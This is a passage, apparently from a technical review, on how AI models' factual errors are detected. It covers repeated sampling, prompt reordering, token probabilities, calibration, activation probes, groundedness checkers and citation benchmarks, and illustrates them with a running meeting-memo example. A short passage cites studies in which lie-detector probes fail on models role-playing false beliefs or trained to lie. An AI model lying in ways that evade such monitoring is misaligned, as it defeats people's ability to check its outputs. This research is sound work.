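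The mix of errors also changes with model size. Tan and colleagues counted both kinds of error in nine models of the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 series, from 1 billion to 72 billion parameters. Inconsistent errors became much rarer as models grew, while the number of self-consistent errors stayed roughly level or rose slightly, so self-consistent errors made up a larger share of a smaller total. By the formula above, semantic entropy would rank a larger model's errors less well even if it ranked each kind as well as before. These models date from 2024, and the trend may not extend to current ones.

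Tan and colleagues' remedy is to bring in a second model. Of the questions on which Qwen2.5 14B made a self-consistent error, only 9.6 percent led Llama 3.1 70B to make the same error consistently. Their cross-model probe gives the question and the first model's answer to a second model, the verifier, and trains a probe on the verifier's activations. It then combines the two probes' scores:

score = (1 − λ) · s_first + λ · s_verifier

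The weight λ is the value that works best on a separate set of labelled answers. For Llama 3.1 8B on SciQ, this raised the AUROC on self-consistent errors from 0.79 to 0.87, and results on such errors improved in every pairing.

When the verifier is much larger than the original model, most of the gain seems to come from the verifier alone. On answers from Qwen2.5 7B, the model's own probe scored 0.825, a probe on Llama 3.1 70B scored 0.874, and the two together scored 0.879. With Qwen2.5 72B as the verifier, the best weight for the original model's probe was zero. The method therefore works more by checking answers with a stronger model than by examining the first model more closely, and it helps only where the stronger model does not make the same mistake.

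### Changing the prompt

Repeated sampling keeps the prompt fixed. In *Rethinking Hallucinations*, Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi (2026) instead varied parts of the prompt that should make no difference, such as the order of the options or of the worked examples before the question. They tested 16 open models on eight multiple-choice benchmarks and found that versions of a prompt with nearly the same overall accuracy can produce different answers to individual questions, which they call prompt multiplicity.

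A model's accuracy can stay stable even when its answers change. Across 20 orderings of the options in Med-HALT, a collection of medical questions, Llama 2 13B Chat's accuracy stayed near 35 percent, with a standard deviation of 0.4 percentage points, but its choice changed at least once on 61 percent of the questions. Five of the six models in the main results changed their choice on at least half of the questions. The sixth, Llama 3 8B Instruct, did so on 31 percent, and its accuracy was almost identical to Llama 2's.

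Those percentages can make the answers seem less stable than they are, because a question counts even if only one of the 20 choices differs. Ganesh and colleagues also use a less strict measure, the chance that two randomly chosen versions of the prompt lead to the same choice, and call an answer stable if that chance is at least 0.8. An answer that appears under 18 of 20 orderings, with one alternative under the other two, just meets this threshold.

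By this measure, two benchmarks with similarly low accuracy contain different kinds of errors. Most errors on TruthfulQA, whose questions target popular misconceptions, were stable, while errors on Med-HALT were far more often unstable, as one would expect from guessing. On a Med-HALT question about a pregnant woman with suspected Lyme disease, Llama 3 8B's choice of drug changed with the order of the options, while Llama 3 8B Instruct chose tetracycline every time, a drug with known risks in pregnancy. Shuffling the options would alert an operator to the first model's error but not to the second's, which is more dangerous because a consistent answer looks reliable.

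Ganesh and colleagues then make a stronger claim, that "detection techniques detect consistency, not correctness". They took four detection scores and, for each of the 16 models, averaged each score separately over correct and incorrect answers. They then used a Wilcoxon test to check whether the 16 differences between these averages tended reliably in one direction. They did the same for stable and unstable answers. Four scores on three benchmarks gave twelve tests of each kind.

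At the usual threshold of 0.05, eleven of the twelve consistency tests were significant, but so were six of the twelve correctness tests. "Not correctness" is therefore too strong. A significant result is also weak evidence that a score separates individual answers well. If a difference has the same sign in all 16 models, the test gives a p-value of about 0.00003 however small the difference is, so the detector could still be almost useless. Averaging may also conceal predictive power, as Ganesh and colleagues acknowledge, so a score could be useful without a significant result. The tests don't cover semantic entropy, because none of the four scores involves resampling. Even the score adapted from SelfCheckGPT is just the probability of "Yes" when the model is asked whether its chosen statement is correct.

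The evidence better fits the narrower claim that these scores find errors mainly to the extent that the errors are unstable. On TruthfulQA, where the errors are mostly stable, none of the four scores separated right from wrong answers significantly, but three of the four did on each of the other two benchmarks. Tan and colleagues likewise found that every detector they tried did worse on errors that repeat. Their probes still reached 0.69 or more on those errors, so at least one kind of detector responds to something besides consistency.

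### Repeatability of current chatbots

Those experiments used open models from 2024 or earlier. Newer studies of current chatbots test consistency as a quality in itself, and they show how much disagreement remains for a detector to use.

Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* is the first report from a benchmark run by the British fact-checking charity. Its staff asked leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks and annotated the responses to 22 of them by hand. The questions ranged from simple facts to contested subjects such as voter ID and asylum support. Consistency, one of five criteria, meant giving materially the same answer over time and when asked in different ways. Chatbots clearly failed this criterion in only "a handful of cases", including one in which a model abandoned a coherent answer altogether. Comparing answers would not reveal other faults, such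 as when chatbots sometimes presented outdated information as current, or when several gave rules from one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied everywhere.

Repeating a question daily is a different test from sampling ten answers in a row. From one day to the next, the provider may update the model, a web search may return different pages, or the government may change the policy in question. If the policy changes, a good chatbot has to change its answer, and one that repeats the old figure is consistent but wrong. Full Fact scores timeliness separately, which helps distinguish these cases.

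In a larger test from Google, *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) gave 18 current models 544 prompts that most people find easy, such as counting the mugs in a picture that aren't steaming. The prompts form 136 families of four closely related versions, and each model answered every prompt six times. The main score is the chance that sixteen runs, four for each prompt in a family, are all correct. GPT-6.2 Astra did best, with 97.8 percent on a single try and 92.4 percent on all sixteen. Claude Opus 5.5 fell from 91.2 to 63.0 percent, partly because refusals count as failures.

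Much of that fall results from how the scores are calculated. If a model gets a prompt right on five of six runs, its single-try score for that prompt is 83 percent. Only five of the fifteen ways to choose four of those six runs avoid the failure, so the chance that all four are correct is one in three. The family's score is the product of four such chances.

A detector that relies on disagreement can catch an error only if the wrong runs look different from one another or from the right ones. On average over the 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from prompts with a mixture of right and wrong runs, where comparing the answers would reveal a problem. The other half came from prompts that a model failed on all six runs. The grading records only whether each run was right, so it doesn't show whether these were self-consistent errors. A model that miscounts the mugs could answer 3 every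 time, or give different wrong answers such as 3, 5 and 6.

The balance between the two differs even among the best models. Over four runs, GPT-6.2 Astra gave a mixture of right and wrong answers on only 0.4 percent of prompts and failed every time on 2.1 percent. GPT-6.2 Sol, which ranked second, gave a mixture on 2.6 percent and failed every time on 1.6 percent. If Astra's repeated failures are mostly the same wrong answer, asking again would expose few of its errors but more than half of Sol's. Reasoning effort also matters. Claude Sonnet 5.5's score on all sixteen runs rose from 35.3 percent at the low setting to 67.6 percent at the highest.

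These rates do not carry over to everyday questions, because Kelly and colleagues kept only prompts that had made at least one earlier model fail, and 73 percent of the wrong answers were errors of visual perception. The pattern of failures is still relevant to checking text. When one of the twelve best models failed anywhere in a family of four related prompts, it usually failed on only one of them and solved the other three on all six runs. So a model's reliable answers to closely related questions are weak evidence about its answer to the question at hand.

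The other finding is that a second model, even one from another company, is more likely than chance to fail where the first one did. In families where at least three models failed, the most-failed prompt accounted for 61 percent of the failed runs on average, compared with 43 percent if each model's failures had fallen on a random prompt. In one family about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed the same version. This does not contradict the small overlap that Tan and colleagues measured, because models can fail the same prompt with different wrong answers.

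## Confidence scores and signals inside the model

Comparing repeated answers requires running the model several times. An operator can get other signals from a single answer, and some from the question alone. The operator can look at the probabilities of the answer's tokens, have the model rate its answer as true or false, ask the model how confident it is, or examine the numbers inside the network while it runs.

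### Token probability

Suppose the assistant writes "It starts at 10:00" and gives the four tokens probabilities of 0.9, 0.95, 0.99 and 0.6. There are several ways to combine these into one score:

- The product, 0.51, is the probability of this exact wording. It penalizes length, since the bare answer "10:00" at the same 0.6 would score higher while meaning the same thing.
- The geometric mean, 0.84, is the fourth root of the product. It removes the length penalty, but the three easy words now mask the doubt about the time. Perplexity, another common score, is one divided by this mean.
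- The minimum, 0.6, belongs to the least likely token, in this case the time.

Computing these scores takes only simple arithmetic on an existing response. But Bouchard and Chauhan note that many providers don't expose the probabilities through their interfaces.

The lowest token probability in a single answer can predict whether a model can solve a problem about as well as comparing several answers does. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues, 2026) tested ways to predict which maths problems the open model Qwen3 4B could solve. It scored the predictions by macro F1, which gives equal weight to solvable and unsolvable problems and has a maximum of 1. The lowest token probability in one answer scored 0.76. Across five answers, a simple consistency measure scored 0.78 and semantic entropy scored 0.75.

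Still, a token's probability describes how likely the text is to continue with that token, which is only indirectly related to truth. If "10:00" and "ten o'clock" share the probability between them, each looks doubtful even when the model assigns little probability to any other time. An error the model learned in training, like the 10:00 in the March memo, can get a high probability.

### P(True)

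P(True) avoids the problem of phrasing by offering two fixed replies. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) sampled an answer from a model, then showed the model the question with that answer and asked whether the answer was (A) True or (B) False. They took the probability of "(A)" as P(True). This requires a second, short run and access to token probabilities, but not to the model's internals.

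For the largest model tested, which had 52 billion parameters, answers with a P(True) above 0.5 were far more likely to be right than answers in general. Without worked examples in the prompt, P(True) usually stayed close to 50 percent. Adding examples helped, mainly by bringing the scores closer to actual success rates. Showing the model five of its own samples also helped for short answers.

The obvious weakness is that the same model writes the answer and judges it. Kadavath and colleagues found that models of all sizes classified the answers of smaller models more easily, and suggest that a model may be overconfident about its own.

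### Calibration

A model is calibrated if its probabilities match how often it is right. If it gives 100 answers at 90 percent confidence and 70 are right, it is overconfident by 20 percentage points. If 90 were right, it would be perfectly calibrated at that level, but ten answers would still be wrong. The score can't be used to identify those ten because all 100 answers have the same score.

Two measures are common. Expected calibration error groups answers by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups. The Brier score is the average squared distance between the stated probability p_i and the outcome y_i, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

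Brier = (1/n) Σ_i (p_i − y_i)²

A lower Brier score is better. For the overconfident assistant, which gives 90 percent confidence every time, the 70 right answers contribute 0.01 each and the 30 wrong ones 0.81 each, for an average of 0.25. It could have achieved perfect calibration and a score of 0.21 using only its overall accuracy, by giving 70 percent confidence every time. But its confidence scores would still not distinguish the 30 errors from the right answers, so the AUROC would be 0.5.

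Conversely, a model that assigned 99 percent confidence to every right answer and 98 percent to every wrong one would be badly calibrated but have an AUROC of 1. A threshold of 98.5 percent would separate its right answers from its wrong ones, while no threshold would help with the model that always assigns 70 percent. Calibration is more useful for estimating how many answers are wrong. A hundred answers at a calibrated 90 percent should contain about ten errors, provided that the questions resemble those used to check the calibration.

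Calibration doesn't prevent errors. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) cites a proof that, under certain assumptions, a model with calibrated token probabilities must give some probability to false facts. The paper adds that a model can have a good calibration score and still make many avoidable errors if its confidence never affects what it writes.

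Later training can also worsen calibration. When Kadavath and colleagues tested versions of their models further trained on human feedback, the probabilities looked very miscalibrated. Such training concentrates probability on the responses that earn the most reward. Raising the temperature to 2.5 largely fixed the miscalibration on three tests, though it changes only how spread out the probabilities are, not which option is most probable.

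### Confidence stated in words

The simplest way to get a probability is to ask the model how likely its answer is to be correct. This works with any chatbot because the operator needs only the text of the reply. However, the model generates this number as text, and it may not match the token probabilities.

The confidence that small models state is often worthless. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that chat models with 3 to 9 billion parameters give near-maximum confidence more than 90 percent of the time, whether or not they are right. The spread of their token probabilities separates right answers from wrong ones substantially better. *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026) audited a deployed model that runs on users' devices. Its stated confidence on factual questions averaged 98.8 percent, with an AUROC of 0.47, where 0.5 is chance.

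Larger models do better, but unevenly. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gave 15 commercial models 200 multiple-choice questions and asked for a probability with each answer. Some questions were unanswerable without having been there, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a certain day. Guessing among four options and reporting 25 percent confidence gives a Brier score of 0.1875, where lower is better. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both scored 0.103, but five models did worse than guessing, including Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite at 0.367. The Brier score also rewards accuracy, so these results don't rank the models on calibration alone. The best models were underconfident on the unanswerable questions, giving probabilities of about 25 percent but answering correctly more often than that.

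Newer models are not always better calibrated. In a test of question-answering agents, *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) found that GPT-5.6 Sol gave almost all its answers a confidence of 90 percent or more. In one condition, it gave 123 such answers with an average confidence of 98.5 percent, but only 83 percent were right, which leaves about 21 errors. Claude Fable 5 was close to calibrated in the same condition.

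Fable 5's advantage nearly disappears on a different task. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) had models guess which text a teenager had written. The correlation between stated confidence and correctness was 0.12 for Fable 5, indistinguishable from zero for GPT-5.6 Sol, and −0.14 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which was slightly more confident when wrong. Average confidence ranged from 62 to 88 percent across models, so stated confidence depended more on which model was answering than on whether the answer was right.

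Stated confidence can still rank hard problems usefully. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra pick 100 open conjectures in geometry and analysis that it rated itself at least 50 percent likely to settle, and state its odds for each. An audit removed 13, and the model attempted the other 87. The odds it gave in advance had an AUROC of 0.714, which is respectable given that the model had already left out every conjecture it rated lower.

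*Beyond Calibration* (2026) compared models' confidence before and after they solved problems, and calibration generally improved afterward. But Claude Sonnet 4.6 became substantially less calibrated on logic problems after solving them, and slightly less calibrated on trivia. Developers publish little that would help an operator choose. According to a survey in *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (2026), GPT-4's technical report was the last for a major frontier model to include calibration curves.

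A model's internal activations may also contain better information about its accuracy than its stated confidence does. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) found well-calibrated information about accuracy along one direction in models' activations, and stated confidence along another, nearly perpendicular direction. Probes are designed to use the internal information directly.

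### Probes on hidden activations

For every token, each layer of the network computes a long list of numbers called hidden activations. A linear probe multiplies each number by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability of error:

p = σ(w · h + b)

where h is the list of activations, w the weights, b a constant, and σ a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Training the probe requires answers that someone has already labelled. Running it costs almost nothing, but it needs the activations, so outsiders can probe models with open weights but not most commercial chatbots.

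The best results for long answers come from Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*. They had Claude 4 Sonnet search the web and label the names, dates, citations and similar details in models' answers as supported or not. They then trained probes that score every token as the model writes it. For a stronger version, the LoRA probe, they also trained a small add-on to the model's weights. The table gives the AUROC on answers from Llama 3.3 70B. The training data contained no prompts from the medical test.

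| Detector | Long factual answers | Long medical answers | Short trivia answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.81 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.81 |
| Linear probe | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.95 |
| LoRA probe | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.98 |

The probes' lead is largest on long answers, which are closer to everyday use. Even so, on long factual answers, the LoRA probe catches 72 percent of the fabricated details at a threshold that also flags 10 percent of the supported ones. If 5 percent of details were fabricated, only about 27 percent of its flags would be right. Obeso and colleagues also tried stopping an answer whenever the score rose too high, but reducing errors meaningfully also eliminated about half of the correct answers. They do not yet consider the method reliable enough for production. It also has trouble with false statements that link two real people or places, because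 no single detail in them is invented.

A probe trained on one model worked nearly as well on text from another, with an AUROC usually within 0.02 to 0.04. The probe likely draws on what the reading model has learned about the subject, since it had no access to the writing model's internal signals of uncertainty. Consistent with this, larger models made better detectors, and their answers were harder to check. If so, the probe provides a second opinion on the answer, like the verifier in Tan and colleagues' method.

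Some probes can predict whether a model will answer correctly before it has written anything. In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) recorded the activations of six open models at the last token of each question. They averaged the activations separately for questions the model went on to answer correctly and incorrectly, then scored each new question by where its activations fell along the line between the two averages. After training on trivia, the probe had an AUROC of 0.68 to 0.83 on questions about people's birth years and 0.73 to 0.88 on questions about which country a city is in. For every model, it beat both stated confidence and a predictor that used only the question's text. On arithmetic word problems, its AUROC was only 0.50 to 0.60.

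This probe seems to detect familiarity. For one model, the wrong answers with the highest scores included a birth year of 1892 for A. A. Milne, the author of *Winnie-the-Pooh*, who was born in 1882. The probe uses only the question, before the model has produced an answer, so a high score can indicate that the subject is familiar to the model but can't establish that the answer is correct.

On reasoning problems, a probe may need to be applied after the model has started reasoning. In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026), a probe applied 48 tokens into the reasoning, before the model had stated any answer, predicted with an AUROC of 0.758 whether the final answer would be right. The test included only 45 wrong answers. Training the model to predict its own success may work even better. Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues trained a version of Qwen3 4B to do this,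 and it reached a macro F1 of 0.85 on mathematics, compared with 0.71 for a probe applied to the question.

### Does a probe detect truth?

A high AUROC shows that something in the activations correlates with truth in the test data. To test whether that signal represents truth or only something correlated with it, one has to change the data so that the correlation no longer holds.

*Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (Levinstein and Herrmann, 2023) tested whether a probe still works when statements are negated. Levinstein and Herrmann rebuilt an earlier probe, which had been trained on labelled statements about topics such as animals, cities and companies, and applied it to the model LLaMA 30B. On scientific facts that it had not seen in training, the probe was right 81 to 83 percent of the time, depending on the layer. On negated versions, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun",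 accuracy fell to between 37 and 41 percent. That is between the roughly 18 percent expected from a probe that ignored the negation and the 50 percent expected from random guessing. Levinstein and Herrmann then added the original scientific facts and 550 negated statements about companies to the training data, but accuracy on the negated facts rose only to between 53 and 60 percent. They conclude that the probe had probably learned a feature that accompanies truth in simple affirmative sentences.

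*Truth is Universal*, a 2024 reply, remedies that failure with a classifier that separates simple true and false statements with 94 percent accuracy. But other changes still defeat many probes. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) tested eight probes on 8,916 responses from three models playing characters with false beliefs, such as a conspiracy theorist. Many of the probes failed, particularly when the right and wrong answers came from the same character. Cooney (2026), in *Did you lie?*, found that probes also weaken sharply on models trained to lie.

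Faithfulness detectors have a similar problem. Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution*, examined RAGTruth, a collection of question answering, summarization and data-to-text responses that annotators had checked against source material. For Llama 2 7B, the annotators found hallucinations in 86 percent of the data-to-text responses but in only about half of the others. A rule that flags only the data-to-text responses, regardless of their content, has an AUROC of 0.712. ReDeEP, a leading detector based on the model's internals, scored 0.732 on the whole collection but only 0.40, 0.64 and 0.58 on the separate tasks. The overall score can exceed all three because AUROC compares pairs of responses, and many pairs in the whole collection combine a hallucinated response from one task with a faithful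 response from another.

A simple linear probe did better than ReDeEP, scoring 0.795 overall and 0.64 to 0.69 within tasks. When Dubanowska and colleagues applied it to a different question set, SQuAD, it scored 0.514. The other detectors scored between 0.48 and 0.55 on SQuAD, so none was much better than guessing. The detectors could have used the type of task as a shortcut, because another probe could tell from the activations, without error, whether a prompt was a data-to-text task.

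This seems to conflict with Obeso and colleagues' 0.87 on unfamiliar medical prompts, but at least two differences between the studies could explain it. Obeso and colleagues trained on long answers about many subjects, and they looked mostly for invented details, a narrower target than unsupported content in general. Dubanowska and colleagues recommend narrower targets, such as whether the model has information about a given person or place. Tan and colleagues' probes, which kept some ability to find self-consistent errors, also transferred between two sets of short factual questions. So probes can generalize, but their score on one kind of text does not predict their score on a very different kind.

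### Geometric statistics

Some detectors avoid labelled training data by measuring the shape of the activations. Yeats, Buckheit and colleagues (2025), in *What do Geometric Hallucination Detection Metrics Actually Measure?*, tested three such statistics on Llama 3.1 8B. The hidden score measures how large a volume the activations of a response's tokens span. For m tokens it is

HS = (1/m) Σ_i log λ_i

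where the λ_i describe how far the activations spread in each direction. Matrix entropy applies the same formula as semantic entropy to each direction's share of the total spread. The attention score measures how strongly each token draws on itself instead of on earlier tokens.

Yeats and colleagues wrote the responses themselves from a template, such as "The answer to 'What is 46 × 53?' is 2438", and introduced one fault at a time. They changed the number, repeated the sentence with conflicting numbers (incoherence) or cut the sentence short (incompleteness). The table gives the AUROC for the most severe version of each fault.

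| Fault | Hidden score | Matrix entropy | Attention score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong number, mathematics | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.86 |
| Wrong number, history | 0.69 | 0.56 | 0.75 |
| Wrong number, counting | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.65 |
| Wrong number, all three subjects | 0.57 | 0.56 | 0.60 |
| Incoherence, all three subjects | 0.03 | 1.00 | 0.08 |
| Incompleteness, all three subjects | 0.83 | 0.39 | 0.83 |

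The figures somewhat overstate performance, since each comes from whichever layer worked best. An AUROC of 0.03 means that incoherent responses nearly always looked less suspect than correct ones on the hidden score. Reversing the score would fix this but make it fail on wrong numbers and incomplete responses. Matrix entropy detects incoherence perfectly but is worse than guessing on incomplete responses. An operator who saw only a high or low value could not tell which fault, if any, had caused it.

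Mixing subjects makes errors harder to detect because the statistics differ more between mathematics and history than between right and wrong answers. To correct for this, Yeats and colleagues changed the number in each response by 1, 2 or 5 in either direction, recalculated the statistic, and measured how far the original stood out from its altered copies. On the smallest errors, across all three subjects, this raised the hidden score's AUROC from 0.56 to 0.96. The method requires knowing which part of the answer to alter and what the plausible alternatives are, which is easy when every answer is a number.

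## Agreement with a source document

A groundedness checker compares an answer with a document and reports whether the document supports the answer. It needs only one answer and no access to the model, and it can also check text that a person wrote. It measures faithfulness to the document, so judging whether the answer is true also requires knowing how reliable the document is.

### Inside a groundedness checker

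A typical checker works in four steps:

1. A program splits the answer into claims and rewrites each one so that it makes sense alone. "It lasts an hour" becomes "The weekly team meeting lasts an hour."
2. A search finds the passages in the source that bear on each claim.
3. An entailment model or an LLM judge decides whether those passages entail the claim, contradict it or are silent on it.
4. A rule combines the verdicts into a score or a flag.

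Suppose the March memo reads, "The weekly team meeting is on Tuesday at 10:00 in Room 4." The assistant answers, "The weekly meeting is on Tuesday in Room 6. It starts at 10:00 and lasts an hour." The meeting has since moved to 11:00, but it is still in Room 4 and does last an hour.

| Claim | Memo's relation to the claim | True now? |
|---|---|---|
| The meeting is on Tuesday. | Entails | Yes |
| It is in Room 6. | Contradicts | No |
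| It starts at 10:00. | Entails | No |
| It lasts an hour. | Silent | Yes |

The memo supports two of the four claims, so a checker that reports the share of supported claims scores the answer 0.5. Two of the four claims are true, but the memo supports only one of them, the claim about the day.

The score depends heavily on how the checker splits the answer and combines the verdicts. If it treats each sentence as one claim, the score is zero, because both sentences contain something the memo does not support. If it passes an answer only when every claim passes, this answer fails, but so does a long answer with one unsupported claim out of forty, even though its supported share is 0.975. Belikova and Rykov point out that the choice of which statements to treat as checkable also changes the denominator. Leaving out the meeting's length as too minor to check would raise this answer's score from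 two in four to two in three.

Google Cloud's *Check grounding with RAG* documents a commercial checker that works sentence by sentence. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a system fetches documents and a model writes its answer from them. The operator submits an answer and up to 200 reference texts. The checker returns citations to the supporting passages and a support score from 0 to 1, which loosely approximates the share of claims that the texts support. It skips sentences such as "Here is what I found." Google Cloud says the checker responds in under half a second, fast enough for a chatbot to check every answer before showing it.

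The reference texts have to entail the whole sentence. In one of Google Cloud's examples, the reference texts are two descriptions of the film *Titanic*. The answer names James Cameron as director and then adds, "It starred Brad Pitt and Kate Winslet". The support score is 0.54. The sentence about Cameron gets a citation and the one about the actors gets none, even though Winslet did star in the film. A reader can't tell from the missing citation which actor is the problem. The output also has no separate verdict for contradiction, so a sentence that gave the wrong room and one that gave an unmentioned length could both appear without citations.

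Each step can introduce its own errors. If the program that splits the answer misses a claim, that claim goes unchecked and the answer can pass with an error in it. If the search misses a footnote that supports a claim, the checker reports that the source does not address the claim.

### From support to truth

If the checker is right, a pass establishes that this source supports the claim. To conclude that the claim is also true, and that it answers the question, one needs four more premises. Each of them can fail while the checker works perfectly:

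- The source is correct. Whoever wrote the memo may have typed 10:00 by mistake when the meeting was at 11:00 all along.
- The source is current. The memo was right in March, but the team moved the meeting in April.
- The source is complete. A second page of the memo might move the first meeting of every month to 2:00. A checker that receives only the first page will pass 10:00 for a date on which it is false.
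- The source is the right one for the question. The sales team may really meet at 10:00, as its own memo states, but the employee who asked works in design.

In the last case, unlike the others, the memo contains no error and the claim is true of the sales team, but the answer is still wrong for that employee. Full Fact's staff saw this kind of fault when chatbots applied the rules of one part of the United Kingdom to all of it. An accurate government page for Scotland could support such an answer.

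A groundedness checker can't test these premises, because it receives only the claim and the source. An operator has to test them some other way, for example by rejecting documents older than a certain date or having someone confirm which team the employee belongs to.

Google Cloud's documentation defines the support score as a measure of how grounded an answer is in the supplied texts, but also describes it as indicating "the overall accuracy of the response". The second description holds only if the texts are correct, current, complete and relevant. The documentation's example of an ungrounded claim is a false one, that Larry Page and Sergey Brin founded Google in 1975. If the supplied text also gave 1975, a checker that worked as described would pass the claim.

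Agreement with a source is stronger evidence that an answer is true when the answer attributes the claim to that source. "According to the March memo, the meeting starts at 10:00" is true even after the meeting has moved, and it shows the employee that the information dates from March. Google Cloud's checker can take such attributions into account if the operator labels each text with its author or title. The documentation gives the example of the text "Toronto is the capital of Ontario" with Wikipedia labeled as its author. The checker treats the claim as grounded if the answer attributes it to Wikipedia, and as less grounded if the answer attributes it to the Government of Ontario.

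A check against the source can also make the opposite error and flag a true claim that the source doesn't contain, such as the meeting's length. An operator who deleted every unsupported claim from the assistant's answer would remove both the wrong room and the correct length, and would keep the wrong time.

### Grounding benchmarks

Grounding benchmarks apply the same kind of check to many answers to compare models. Google DeepMind (2024) launched a widely used one, FACTS Grounding, with 1,719 examples, each containing a document, a request and instructions for the model. Three models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o, served as judges. They first disqualified responses that failed to address the request, then checked whether the document supported the remaining responses. The final score averaged their verdicts. Without the first stage, a model could score well by copying one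 sentence from each document.

*The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) gives results for a second version with improved judges. It also reports how the same models did on factual questions they had to answer from memory, with Wikipedia as the standard. Both columns are percentages, with margins of error of about two to three points.

| Model | Grounded in the document | Correct from memory |
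|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74.2 | 63.2 |
| GPT-5 | 69.6 | 55.8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 69.0 | 76.4 |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 62.1 | 30.6 |
| GPT-5.1 | 50.0 | 43.2 |
| o3 | 36.2 | 57.1 |

Newer models have since replaced these, but the results show that a model's accuracy from memory and its faithfulness to a document don't always match. Gemini 3 Pro scored 13 points higher than its predecessor on accuracy from memory but 5 points lower on faithfulness to a document. GPT-5 and o3 were about equally accurate from memory, yet GPT-5 scored nearly twice as high on faithfulness. An operator can't infer how faithfully a model will summarize a memo from how much it knows, or the reverse.

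FACTS Grounding was designed to credit a response only if the source document supports all of it, so a score of 74 percent doesn't mean that 26 percent of the model's claims lacked support. If each response has 15 claims, and each claim has an independent 98 percent chance of being supported, about 74 percent of responses will pass (0.98^15 ≈ 0.74). Responses that fail to address the request lower the score further.

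The quality of the checker also limits these comparisons. Vectara has ranked models by hallucination rate since 2023, originally using its own detection model, HHEM. In *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025), the company says it added FaithJudge, an LLM judge guided by human-labelled examples of hallucinations, because current detection methods have limitations. It claims that FaithJudge substantially improves automated evaluation.

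### Three tests of a citation

When a model supplies its own citations, a reader can check three things:

- Does the cited work exist? Looking it up is enough to find out.
- Does the work support the claim? Someone, or a checker, has to read the relevant part.
- Did the model rely on the work when it wrote the claim? Reading the work can't settle this.

A citation can pass one test and fail the next. The March memo exists, but it doesn't support a claim about the meeting's length. It does support the 10:00 start, but the assistant may have learned that time in training and added the citation afterwards.

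In an example response in Google Cloud's documentation, the citation for the *Titanic* sentence "It was released in 1997" appears to point to the one of two supplied descriptions that does not mention 1997. The other description gives the year twice. The supplied texts therefore support the claim, but the cited one apparently does not.

Testing whether the assistant's answer relies on the memo requires an experiment. An operator could change the time in the memo to 2:00, ask again and see whether the answer changes. If the assistant still answers 10:00, it is not getting the time from the memo, so correcting the memo won't correct the answer. If the memo were later corrected to 11:00, the assistant might still answer 10:00 and cite the corrected memo.

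In *HalluHard*, Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) test reliance more indirectly. If they can find the cited source and verify the passage the model quotes from it, they treat this as evidence that the model is drawing on that document. A correct quotation shows that the text reached the model through training or a search, but not that the model based its claim on the passage, since it could have produced the claim first and then found a quotation to fit.

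### Citations with and without web search

HalluHard mainly addresses the first two questions, whether cited works exist and whether they support the claims. It has 950 opening questions about legal cases, research papers, medical guidelines and programming. A second model plays the user and asks two follow-up questions, and the tested model has to cite sources for its factual claims throughout. For each claim, an LLM judge searches the web, retrieves the full text of the cited source where it can, including PDFs, and gives separate verdicts on the reference and the content. A claim counts as a hallucination if either the reference or the content fails.

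The full text of a source matters because a citation can be relevant and still not support the claim. In one example from Fan and colleagues, a model correctly cites the paper behind SimpleQA, a set of factual questions, but describes the set as covering time-sensitive knowledge. The paper requires answers that do not change over time. A judge that saw only the title or a short search excerpt could easily miss the error.

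The table gives hallucination rates in percent for the two models tested both with and without web search.

| Questions | GPT-5.2-thinking | GPT-5.2-thinking with search | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.5 with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal | 33.5 | 35.6 | 44.8 | 33.0 |
| Research | 75.3 | 52.6 | 84.0 | 29.6 |
| Medical | 74.0 | 48.8 | 85.6 | 29.2 |
| Programming | 32.2 | 15.8 | 25.7 | 29.0 |
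| Average | 53.8 | 38.2 | 60.0 | 30.2 |

Search cut Opus 4.5's average rate in half and GPT-5.2-thinking's by more than a quarter, but the rate rose slightly for GPT-5.2-thinking on legal questions and for Opus 4.5 on programming. The averages also combine two units. For programming, where citations are uncommon, the judge checked for invented packages and functions and marked whole responses as right or wrong, while in the other three areas it marked individual claims. Across those three areas alone, search lowered the average rate from 71 to 31 percent for Opus 4.5 and from 61 to 46 percent for GPT-5.2-thinking.

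These rates measure how often claims lack support in their cited sources, not how often they are false. A true claim counts as a hallucination if the cited source doesn't contain it, and a false claim passes if a real source makes the same mistake. The questions are deliberately hard, and half of the research questions concern papers with only 5 to 30 citations. Both models date from 2025 and have successors, so the figures are better evidence of which kinds of failure remain after a search than of how often current models fail.

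Fan and colleagues give separate verdicts on the research questions, which makes that comparison possible. In the table below, the third column of figures is the first minus the second. It gives the share of all claims that cite a real, correctly identified work that doesn't support them.

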